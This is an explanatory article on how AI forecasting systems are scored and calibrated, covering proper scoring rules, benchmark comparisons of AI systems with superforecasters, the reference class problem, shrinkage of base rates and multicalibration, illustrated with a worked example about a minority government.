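# How an AI forecaster should combine its own probability estimates and stay calibrated

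## What does it mean for an AI's probabilities to match observed frequencies?

An AI forecaster is a system that estimates the probability of events whose outcomes it does not yet know. Today it is usually a language model that can search the web. A user enters a question such as "Will the central bank cut its rate in December?", and the system gathers evidence and gives a probability between 0 and 1. Meteorologists and political analysts have made such forecasts for decades, and the same scoring methods apply to AI systems.

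The system often ends up with several estimates for the same question. Suppose the question is whether a minority government will fall within a year. In that country, 30% of past minority governments fell within a year, compared with 10% across Europe. Each figure is a base rate, the frequency of the event in a reference class, which is a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the present one. The system then attempts the question five times from scratch, finding different articles each time, and these independent runs give 0.12, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40. On a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens, the contract costs 24 cents, which one can read as a probability of 0.24. The user wants a single probability, but the system has eight estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.40.

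The numbers here are invented, but real systems face much the same problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster that takes up to ten steps per run. At each step, it searches or fetches data, then revises a probability and a written summary of the evidence. It combines five runs per question. The prompt includes the market price for questions from a prediction market and a base rate for questions about data series. On one tournament question, all five runs started at 0.5 and then diverged, with a standard deviation of 0.20, because different search queries led to different evidence.

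### Calibration and resolution

Whether the government falls or survives, the outcome won't show that 0.24 was the right probability. We can only check probabilities over many questions. A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which it gave a 70% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability.

Both base rates in the example could pass this test. A forecaster is calibrated over Europe if it answers 0.10 for every minority government there, and calibrated over this one country if it answers 0.30 for every minority government in it. The two answers still differ for the government in question, so we can't choose between them by calibration alone.

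Calibration does not measure resolution, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. (A question also "resolves" when its outcome becomes known, but that is a different use of the word.) The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 finding by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, could make this distinction 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. Two groups could differ this much in resolution even if both were perfectly calibrated.

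### Scoring a forecast

The most common score for yes/no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the government in the example falls, an answer of 0.40 scores 0.36 and an answer of 0.10 scores 0.81. If it survives, those answers score 0.16 and 0.01.

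The reason for squaring the difference becomes clear from the forecaster's side. Say it believes the probability is q and reports p. The score it should expect, given its own belief, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's reported probability p doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero when p equals its belief q. So the forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting what it believes. If its belief is 0.7, its expected score is 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9, and 0.30 if it reports 1. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

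Some natural-looking scores reward forecasters for exaggerating. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between the forecast p and the outcome o, a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so again lower is better. Its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has slope (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is lowest at p = q. It differs from the Brier score mainly near 0 and 1. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.01%, the Brier score is only slightly higher, at 0.9998, while the log score doubles to 9.2. After a forecast of exactly zero, the log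 score is infinite. Murphy's system limits submitted answers to between 0.02 and 0.98, which caps the log score for any one forecast at about 3.9.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. The result depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose events given 0.6 happen 80% of the time and events given 0.8 happen 60% of the time, with equally many of each. If the two groups are in separate bins, each bin has a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. A single bin containing both groups has an average forecast of 0.7 and an observed frequency of 0.7, so the ECE is zero.

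### A hundred days of weather

The Brier score contains both calibration and resolution, and a little more algebra separates them. Take all the forecasts that share one stated value f, and let g be the frequency with which their events happened. The identity above applies again, with f as the report and g in place of the belief, so the average Brier score within this group is (f − g)² + g(1 − g). Now average over all groups, weighting each by its size, and let b be the frequency of the event over all cases together. The average of g(1 − g) falls short of b(1 − b) by exactly the average of (g − b)². This gives

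Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (f − g)². It is a penalty, despite its name, and is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution is the average of (g − b)², which grows as the groups' frequencies differ more from the overall frequency. Uncertainty is b(1 − b) and depends only on the events.

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days, so that uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Forecaster A forecasts a 0.3 probability of rain every day. A's calibration is perfect because it rains on 30% of those days, but A has no resolution because all the forecasts fall into one group.

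Forecaster B says 0.8 on 25 days, 15 of them rainy, and 0.2 on the other 75, also with 15 rainy. The 0.2 matches the observed frequency exactly. The 0.8 is too high, since it rained on 60% of those days, and this gives B a reliability penalty of 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.01. B's resolution is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.03.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | Log score |
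| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

B does better than A on both proper scores but worse on ECE. Training a system only to minimise ECE would therefore push it towards A's behaviour.

Whether B is also more useful depends on what the user does with the forecasts. For example, an outdoor market organiser who loses 100 if it rains on an open day, and can cancel beforehand for 40, should cancel whenever the chance of rain is above 0.4. With A's forecasts she never cancels and loses 3,000 over the hundred days. With B's she cancels 25 times, for 1,000, and loses 1,500 on the 15 rainy days when B had put the chance of rain at 0.2, for a total of 2,500. A's perfect calibration didn't help her, because she can't use a constant forecast to choose which days to cancel.

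But B's miscalibration can also hurt her. If cancelling costs 70, she should cancel only when the probability of rain is above 0.7. B's stated 0.8 leads her to cancel on days when the real frequency of rain is 0.6, and she loses 3,250 in total, more than the 3,000 she would have lost with A.

Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor resolution. Someone who noticed the pattern could replace B's 0.8 with 0.6 and lower the Brier score to 0.18. Suppose another forecaster gives rain a probability of 0 on every rainy day and 1 on every dry day. Its Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but its resolution is 0.21, the highest possible for these days, and swapping its two answers makes it perfect. Changing A's number wouldn't help, because A gives the same forecast every day and so provides no information about which days are more likely to be rainy.

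Uncertainty matters when comparing forecasters who answered different questions. In a desert where it rains on two days in a hundred, a forecaster who always says 0.02 gets a Brier score of about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0, but has no skill. In Murphy's tests, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

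This problem affects ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this benchmark, which uses yes/no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices, and half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Superforecasters answered one round, in July 2024. The latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty.

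The gap between AI models and superforecasters on these adjusted scores has closed quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model in its sample, GPT-4.5, at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081. By spring 2026 the gap was 0.017, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions.

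"Parity" here means that the institute could not reject the hypothesis of equal accuracy. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI, about 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A small or noisy sample can produce such values even when a real difference exists. The institute also warns that its statistical link to 2024 grows less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* presses that point. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, while Good Judgment's forecasters work in teams and revise theirs. Good Judgment also questions whether the AI systems are forecasting or mostly repeating the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

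*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, tests the suspicion on 423,396 resolved market forecasts from the benchmark's public data. It uses the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. A forecaster that submitted the price it saw would have scored about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. The two that came closest to doing significantly better were Cassi AI's system, at 76.6, and the superforecaster median, at 75.6. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. So when those models had a market price among their estimates, they would on the whole have done better to submit the price.

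Resemblance to the price does not prove copying, as Dominus says, and the market is hard to beat on this benchmark because half of the market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1 and were close to settled. But Murphy's results suggest the same thing. A baseline with no language model, which used market prices where they existed and base rates elsewhere, scored 69.9 on the Brier Index over 400 questions. Murphy's system beat it by 3.4 points. The gain was clear on dataset questions (4.5 points), but the gain on market questions (2.3 points) could be due to chance.

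Murphy ran this test on questions that had already resolved, using filters to keep later information out of the searches, but an audit still flagged 1.5% of the results that passed the filters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, casts doubt on claims that AI matches superforecasters when they rest on such tests, because information about the outcome can leak in.

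Metaculus's own tournaments avoid both weaknesses. Its professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions as the AI systems over the same months, before anyone knows the outcome. The AI systems can't see the Pros' forecasts. In the head-to-head score, zero means equal performance and a negative number means the Pros did better. The team of the best AI systems scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027, but it then reported a score of −1.25 for the spring 2026 tournament, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a summer score of −0.26 (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual AI system that summer, down from nine in spring.

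AI systems have also begun to win open competitions. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. The winner's developer said he had spent less than 150 hours on it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, compared recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

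The Metaculus series seems to be the best evidence, and it suggests that good AI systems forecast about as well as very good humans on questions that resolve within months. It doesn't show what kind of errors remain, because a total score combines calibration with resolution (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't). Two forecasters can therefore get the same score when one only needs its probabilities adjusted and the other needs better information.

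The evidence is thinner for other kinds of question. ForecastBench has only yes/no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, while many decisions turn on a quantity. (On the 21 numeric questions of the spring Metaculus tournament the AI team was ahead of the Pros, but 21 is very few.)

Conditional questions are about how likely one event is if another happens, such as a recession if a certain party wins the election. In 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported, after conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, that the institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. This account is second-hand, and the institute's new benchmark for conditional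 questions was still months away.

The same post reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. A forecaster can be calibrated across all its questions and still be badly off within one field. But advances in AI tend to happen together, so many misses there may be closer to one large miss, which is weak evidence of a lasting fault.

There is almost no evidence on how well AI forecasts over several years match observed frequencies. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment is still better over that range, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

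## Which reference class should a base rate come from, and how can several be combined?

The minority government in the example had a 30% chance of falling within a year based on its own country's record, and a 10% chance based on Europe's. The forecaster could also count governments with a first-time prime minister, or governments in years of high inflation, and each count would probably give another number. This is the reference class problem, which Hans Reichenbach described in 1949. He pointed out that to find the probability of an individual event, we first have to put it in a class, and it belongs to many classes with different frequencies.

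Adding detail about the case doesn't settle which reference class to use. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, consider the probability that a woman named Alice will die within twelve months. A life insurer could look up the death rate for people of her age, gender and blood pressure, or also match on her weight, job, marital status and vaccination history. These choices will generally give different rates. If the insurer uses everything it knows about her, the class becomes too small for any statistics.

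### The narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, describes this as still the widely held view. It is appealing because a country's own record, for example, reflects its constitution and parties, which a European average obscures.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as "reliable". Suppose the government depends on the votes of a small party that has just changed its leader. The forecaster finds eight earlier European cases like this, and in three of them the government fell within a year. That is a rate of 37.5%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 76%. The forecaster might decide to keep the European rate of 10% unless the narrow class's interval excludes it. Here the interval includes 10%, so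 the forecaster would answer 10%. But if four of the eight governments had fallen, the interval would start at 16%, and the forecaster would switch to the narrow class and answer 50%, so one more fallen government would raise the forecast by 40 percentage points.

In 1974, the philosopher Henry Kyburg built a formal system for choosing a reference class. In *The Reference Class* (1983), he conceded that the system had a major practical difficulty, since it was hard to be sure of having the right class when working through examples, and he offered a revised framework.

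Courts have the same trouble, since a party to a case can pick the reference class that suits it. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, a legal essay, proposes borrowing from model selection, the part of statistics that compares models by how well they are likely to predict new data. In the government example, the forecaster could compare a scheme that gives every government in Europe the same rate with one that gives each country its own. It would fit both to part of the record and check which predicts the rest better. Separate rates will predict better if countries differ and their records are long enough that the rates aren't mostly noise. This is a better test than an arbitrary minimum number of cases, but the forecaster still uses only one scheme and ignores what it could have learned from the other.

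### Does the problem depend on what "probability" means?

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that every major interpretation of probability runs into the problem, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. Frequentists can state the probability that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, but they can't state an unconditional probability that he will. People who treat probability as degree of belief can avoid the problem only by allowing any coherent belief. Then 10%, 30% and 90% are equally good answers for the government, and the number can't guide action. Once they require beliefs to fit known frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies to use. Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are basic, so a probability always comes with some description of the case.

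*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar argument in reply to the philosopher Fuller, who proposed treating individual probabilities as credences (degrees of belief) instead of propensities (physical tendencies). This change leaves open which objective facts should constrain the credences. Calling an AI forecaster's 24% a belief leaves the same question open. Unless the belief is arbitrary, it rests on some selection of past cases, even if nobody recorded which ones.

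In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) accepts that probabilities depend on the choice of reference class but denies that this is a problem. He sees every probability as the output of a prediction method, which picks out some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Looking up a base rate is one such method. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with the same genetic mutation, but other doctors could have used other classes. Even choosing a class doesn't fix the number, because two mortality tables can give different rates for the same class. Höltgen advises choosing the method that one expects to be calibrated on the sets of cases one cares about. He calls predictions calibrated on a set if their probabilities add up to the number of events that happen in it.

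Suppose an insurer pays out whenever a minority government falls within a year. If it covers 200 governments across Europe and gives each a 10% probability of falling, it expects 20 payouts and, at the historical rate, makes 20. If it covers only ten governments, all in the one country, it expects one payout at the same 10% but makes three. So 10% is a good estimate for the Europe-wide business but too low for the single-country one.

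Höltgen seems right that the purpose of the forecast should guide the choice of class. But with unlimited data the insurer would have little to choose, because it could give each country its own rate. Those rates would be calibrated for both businesses and would also separate risky governments from safe ones. The hard cases come from small classes, and the insurer can't use his criterion to estimate the future rate for a class with eight past cases. He also grants that calibration is hard to hope for when someone makes only a few grave decisions, and suggests that more caution may be sensible there. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* concludes that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual.

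### Shrinking a narrow class towards a broad one

When one reference class is nested inside another, the forecaster can combine their base rates using shrinkage, also called partial pooling. The estimate starts at the broad class's rate and moves towards the narrow class's rate as the narrow class includes more cases.

The forecaster first treats the broad rate as if it were a number of past cases. Say it gives the European rate the weight of 20 cases. At 10%, that amounts to 20 imaginary governments, 2 of which fell. It then adds the real cases from the narrow class, where 3 of 8 fell:

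(2 + 3) / (20 + 8) = 5/28 ≈ 0.18

In general, if the broad rate is b, the prior is worth m cases, and k of the n narrow cases ended in the event,

estimate = (mb + k) / (m + n)

This is also a weighted average of the two rates, with weight n/(m + n) on the narrow one. Here that weight is 8/28, so the estimate stays fairly close to 10%. If 30 of 80 governments had fallen, the same formula would give 32%, and for 300 of 800 it would give 37%. It also removes the jump. With four falls among the eight cases instead of three, the estimate goes from 18% to 21%. (In Bayesian terms, the forecaster's prior for the true rate of the narrow class is a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1, and the formula gives the mean of its posterior.)

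The forecaster can estimate m from data, because m should depend on how much the true rates of comparable classes differ. Suppose it sorts the 200 European governments into ten groups of 20, according to the kind of support they relied on. The groups' observed rates vary partly by luck. Even if every group had a true rate of exactly 10%, the observed rates would have a variance of about 0.1 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.0045. The forecaster finds a variance of 0.0088. It attributes the excess, 0.0043, to real differences between the groups, which means that their true rates have a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. A beta distribution with mean b has a variance of b(1 − b)/(m + 1), so

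m = b(1 − b)/variance − 1 = 0.09/0.0043 − 1 ≈ 20

If the true rates had a standard deviation of 15 points instead, the prior would be worth only 3 cases and the forecast would be 30%.

Ten groups are too few to estimate m precisely. The observed variance could easily have been 0.0050 by chance. The excess would then have been 0.0005, m would have been about 180, and the forecast would have been 11%. A forecaster with so little data should try several values of m and see how much its forecast changes.

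Another way to choose the weight is leave-one-out cross-validation. The forecaster hides one past case at a time, predicts it from the others using several different weights, and keeps the weight that scores best overall. Murphy uses this method to set the prior's variance in a related calculation, which moves the average of a system's runs towards a base rate or market price, and moves it further when the runs disagree more.

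Shrinkage goes wrong if the forecaster already has reason to think the narrow class is unusual. If the new leaders in the eight cases had all campaigned on bringing the government down, the European average would be a poor starting point.

It can also go wrong if the forecaster picks the class after looking at the results, a particular risk for an AI that can look up many classes quickly. Suppose the AI checks twenty separate classes of eight governments each, and the true rate in every class is the European 10%. Each class still has a 3.8% chance of showing three or more falls, and there is a 54% chance that at least one of the twenty will. Shrinkage guards against this only if the forecaster estimates m from all the classes it looked at, including those with unremarkable results.

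### When two classes overlap

Often neither class lies inside the other. Suppose the government is in the country with the 30% rate and relies on a single outside party for its majority. Across Europe, 20% of governments that relied on a single outside party fell within a year. The forecaster needs the rate for governments with both features.

The rates in the two classes don't determine the rate in their overlap. Suppose 20 of the 200 European governments fell. The country had 10 of the 200, and 3 of those fell. Fifty of the 200 relied on a single party, and 10 of those fell. Three governments belong to both classes. The rate in the overlap is 100% if those three were the ones that fell in the country, and 0% if they all survived and the country's three falls were among its other seven governments. In both cases the rate is still 30% for the country, 20% for single-party governments and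 10% overall.

Reichenbach thought that in this situation one should draw no conclusion and look for data on the overlap. But a forecaster has to answer, and reasonable-looking rules give very different numbers:

| Rule | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Thorn's rule, which compares pairs of cases | 10% |
| Average the two class rates | 25% |
| Multiply the chances of survival | 38% |
| Assume the two features are independent given the outcome | 49% |

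Averaging treats the two rates as estimates of the same number, so the answer always lies between them. Thorn reports that Kyburg and Teng proposed in 2001 concluding only that the probability lies in that range, here from 20% to 30%. But both classes are riskier than Europe as a whole. If the country's risk and the risk from a single partner have different sources, a government with both risks should be in more danger than the typical member of either class.

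The 49% assumes that the features are independent given the outcome. This means that among governments that fell, those in this country were as likely as those elsewhere to have relied on one party, and the same holds among governments that survived. Across Europe, 10 of the 20 governments that fell (50%) relied on one party, as did 40 of the 180 that survived (22%). If those shares hold in this country, we should expect 1.5 of its 3 fallen governments and about 1.56 of its 7 surviving ones to have relied on one party. Of those roughly 3.06 one-party-reliant governments, 1.5 fell, which is 49%.

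The same calculation in odds shows how the overall rate enters. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) The odds of falling are 1/9 in Europe, 3/7 in the country and 1/4 with a single partner. So the country multiplies the European odds by 3.86 and the single partner multiplies them by 2.25. Both together give

1/9 × 3.86 × 2.25 ≈ 0.96

and odds of 0.96 correspond to a probability of 0.49.

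John Pollock derived the same formula in a different way in 2011. He considered all the ways of choosing an outcome and two classes with the given rates from a very large population, and showed that in nearly all of them the rate in the overlap is close to the value the formula gives. Thorn objects that this makes us almost certain of a frequency we have never observed. The objection seems fair, since a count of possible arrangements isn't evidence about which one we are in.

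Thorn also finds some of the results peculiar. If the overall rate is 1% and both classes have a rate of 50%, the formula gives 99%. But a feature that raises a 1% risk to 50% is very strong evidence, and two such features, if independent, should leave little doubt. The more serious weakness is that the forecaster still has to choose a reference class, the one that supplies the overall rate. With an overall rate of 5% instead of 10%, the forecast for the government rises from 49% to 67%. With 20%, it drops to 30%, because relying on a single party would then be no riskier than average.

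Thorn's own rule doesn't use an overall rate. It pairs each of the country's ten governments with each of the fifty that relied on one party, which makes 500 pairs, and keeps only the pairs in which both governments had the same outcome. Both fell in 30 pairs and both survived in 280, so the rate is 30/310, or about 10%. Thorn argues that we should prefer this rate because the pairs form a more specific class than either of the original ones. The rule gives sensible answers in some cases, such as 50% for class rates of 60% and 40%, but its answer here is hard to accept, because a government with two signs of above-average risk gets the European average. The formula is the same as the one that assumes independence given the outcome, with the overall rate set at 50%.

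A referee pointed out a further difficulty to Thorn. With class rates of 75% and 25%, pairs give 50%, but triples formed by using one of the classes twice can give 25%. Thorn has to limit the size of such groupings to get back to 50%, and he has only an indirect argument for the limit.

Knowing the causes can support yet another answer. Suppose a court in this country can dissolve parliament, a single partner can walk out, and either event brings down a government that would otherwise have survived. If these risks are independent, the forecaster can multiply the chances of survival. Survival is 90% in Europe as a whole, 70% in the country (7/9 of the European figure) and 80% with a single partner (8/9 of it). With both risks, survival is 0.9 × 7/9 × 8/9, or 62%, so the chance of falling is 38%. But if the country's governments fall more often because nearly all of them rely on a single partner,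 both rates reflect the same risk, and multiplying would count it twice.

The forecaster can check for this without knowing what happened to the governments in the overlap. Independence given the outcome implies that about three of the country's ten governments relied on one party. If all ten did, the overlap is the country's whole record, and its rate is 30%. A count of three is compatible with independence but doesn't prove it, since all three governments might have survived.

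If the forecaster does know the outcomes in the overlap, it can use shrinkage again. If it gives the 49% a weight of ten cases, and one of the three governments in the overlap fell, its estimate becomes (4.9 + 1)/(10 + 3), or about 45%.

With hundreds of cases, the forecaster could fit a logistic regression, a model that estimates how much each feature adds to the log odds of the event. A term for the combination of features would show whether they reinforce each other. Höltgen notes that such a model can be calibrated even if no two cases have the same inputs, so it does more than look up frequencies. Reference classes are still useful for testing the model. Roth and colleagues point out that one can average a model's predictions over any large class and compare the result with the observed rate, and multicalibration extends this to many overlapping classes at once.

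### What AI forecasters do with base rates

Murphy tested how much his forecasting system gains from a ready-made base rate. The rates he could supply for ForecastBench's dataset questions include 0.58 for share prices, 0.42 for economic series from the FRED database, and 0.00 for tenfold spikes in armed conflict.

His baseline without a language model, which submitted these rates as its forecasts, had a Brier Index of 58.3 on the dataset questions. Murphy's full system scored 62.7, but he found that giving it the rates had a negligible effect. He attributes this to the system finding better data through search. For many of these questions, it also had tools that fetch the past values of the series. In terms of shrinkage, the evidence about the particular case outweighed the prior.

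The baseline's gain depended on how finely Murphy divided the questions. He gave the Wikipedia questions four separate rates: 0.00 for vaccines, 0.01 for rises of at least 1% in a chess player's rating, 0.68 for chess rankings and 0.99 for swimming records. If there were equally many of each, a single pooled rate would be 0.42, with an expected Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The four separate rates would have an expected score of 0.06.

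Murphy says in one place that the rates come from data before each question, and in another that they come from all ForecastBench questions. If the test questions were included in the rates, the baseline's score looks slightly better than it should. Rates of zero also need care, because an event that has never happened in a class can still happen. Shrinkage keeps the forecast above zero. For example, if an event happened in none of 100 cases, a prior worth 20 cases at 10% gives a forecast of 1.7%.

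On market questions, by contrast, including the market price in the prompt improved the system's score substantially. So search seems to have made up for a missing base rate but not for a missing price. Murphy also found that the language model struggled to interpret raw data on questions from DBnomics, another economic database, so he had the system submit the output of a simple statistical model instead.

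These results may not carry over to a question like the one about the minority government. Many of the dataset questions have a long series behind them, and the system could retrieve the history needed to compute a base rate. A political question may have only eight relevant precedents, scattered across several countries. Murphy also chose the classes himself, so his test doesn't show which classes a language model would pick. On the tournament question where all five runs started at 0.5, the system had neither a base rate nor a price, and it started from a default.

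A system that looks up a base rate can still count the same evidence twice. Suppose it starts from the country's base rate of 30%, then raises its forecast to 40% after reading an article about how unstable the country's governments are. The article describes the same record that produced the 30%, so it doesn't justify the increase. Only evidence that distinguishes this government from the others in its class should move the forecast away from the class's rate.

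## What should be done when two equally well-tested models disagree about one case?

Two forecasting models can match the same record equally well and still disagree about the next case. In the record of 200 European minority governments, 20 fell within a year. Suppose one model uses only the country. It gives 0.30 to governments in the country where 3 of 10 fell, and 0.09 to all the others, of which 17 of 190 fell. Another model uses only parliamentary support. It gives 0.20 to governments that rely on a single outside party and 0.07 to the rest. Both models match the frequencies in the record, and their Brier scores are 0.088 and 0.087. But the government in the example is in that country and relies on a single outside party, so the country model gives it 0.30 and the support model gives it 0.20. If it had several partners instead, the forecasts would be 0.30 and 0.07.

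Machine-learning researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) gives a medical example. Guidelines recommend aspirin for people at high risk of coronary heart disease but not for people at low risk, and doctors can choose among three validated scores to estimate that risk. When a study applied all three to a nationally representative population, the advice depended on the choice of score for at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin.

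### What the data can settle

A single outcome can't show which model was right, and even a long record can't always reveal the probability of a single event. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half of all days at random before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Rainfall records would look the same in both worlds, so a forecaster can't use them to tell whether tomorrow's chance of rain is 50% or is either 0% or 100%.

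A forecaster can, however, test a model's average forecast over a large class by comparing it with the observed rate. If 1,000 comparable governments each had a 30% chance of falling, and fell independently of one another, the observed rate would be within three percentage points of 30% about 95% of the time. For example, 47 of the governments that relied on a single party were outside the country with the bad record. The country model gives them a probability of 0.09, and the support model gives them 0.20. If 9 of the 47 fell, or 19%, that is evidence against the country model, even though its forecasts are right on average both inside and outside that country.

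### Multicalibration

A model that passes this test on many classes at once is multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to prevent a kind of unfairness. For example, a lender could assign everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would hurt members who were very likely to repay.

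The definition of multicalibration starts with one group and a tolerance, say 0.05. A model is calibrated on the group if, for each forecast it gives, the members who receive that forecast have an average true probability within 0.05 of it. The model may fail this for up to 5% of the group, since some forecasts are too rare to check. It is multicalibrated on a collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is calibrated on every one of them. In practice, one compares forecasts with observed frequencies, which are close to the average probabilities when the groups are large and the outcomes are not strongly linked.

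A simpler version of the algorithm only makes the average forecast in each group match the observed frequency. It starts by giving every case a forecast of 0.5. Then it looks for a group where the average forecast differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance, shifts every forecast in that group by the gap, and repeats until it finds no such group. The example below uses three groups: all 200 governments, the 10 in the country, and the 50 with a single partner.

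| Governments | Number | Everyone −0.40 | Then single partner +0.10 | Then country +0.17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the country, single partner | 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| In the country, other support | 7 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Elsewhere, single partner | 47 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Elsewhere, other support | 143 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | | 0.0900 | 0.0875 | 0.0861 |

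The last shift is 0.17 because the country's ten forecasts averaged 0.13 before it, and the observed rate was 0.30. The shift also raises the average over all 200 governments to 0.13, but this is within 0.05 of the true rate of 0.10, so the algorithm stops. With a tolerance near zero, the algorithm would keep making smaller corrections, and the four forecasts would settle at 0.39, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.06.

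One might worry that fixing one group forever breaks another. The Brier score rules this out. Let f be the forecast, y the outcome, and Δ the average of y − f over the group, which is the gap. After a shift by Δ, the average squared error in the group is

average of (y − f − Δ)² = average of (y − f)² − Δ²

So every shift lowers the squared error in its group by the square of the gap. If each group contains at least a share s of all cases and the tolerance is t, every shift lowers the overall Brier score by at least st². The score starts at 0.25 and can't go below zero, so there can be at most 0.25/(st²) shifts. In the example, s and t are both 0.05, so the limit is 2,000 shifts, but the algorithm made three.

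A model can match a group's average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose every case in a group has a true probability of 0.5, and a model gives half of them 1 and the other half 0. Its average forecast is correct, but every individual forecast is off by 0.5. The full algorithm sorts each group's members into bins by their current forecast and shifts only the bins whose average is off. The same argument shows that this algorithm also stops. But each shift moves cases between bins, so the algorithm keeps checking new sets of cases against the same data and can overfit. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with methods from differential privacy, which use random noise to keep results from depending too closely on any single record.

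They also prove that making an accurate model multicalibrated reduces its accuracy very little at most, and improves it if the corrections are large. But it can take a lot of data. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises steeply for small groups and tight tolerances. For groups of at least 10% and a tolerance of 0.1, the main term in their bound is 10 million cases, before constants. The bound covers the worst case, so real problems may need far fewer.

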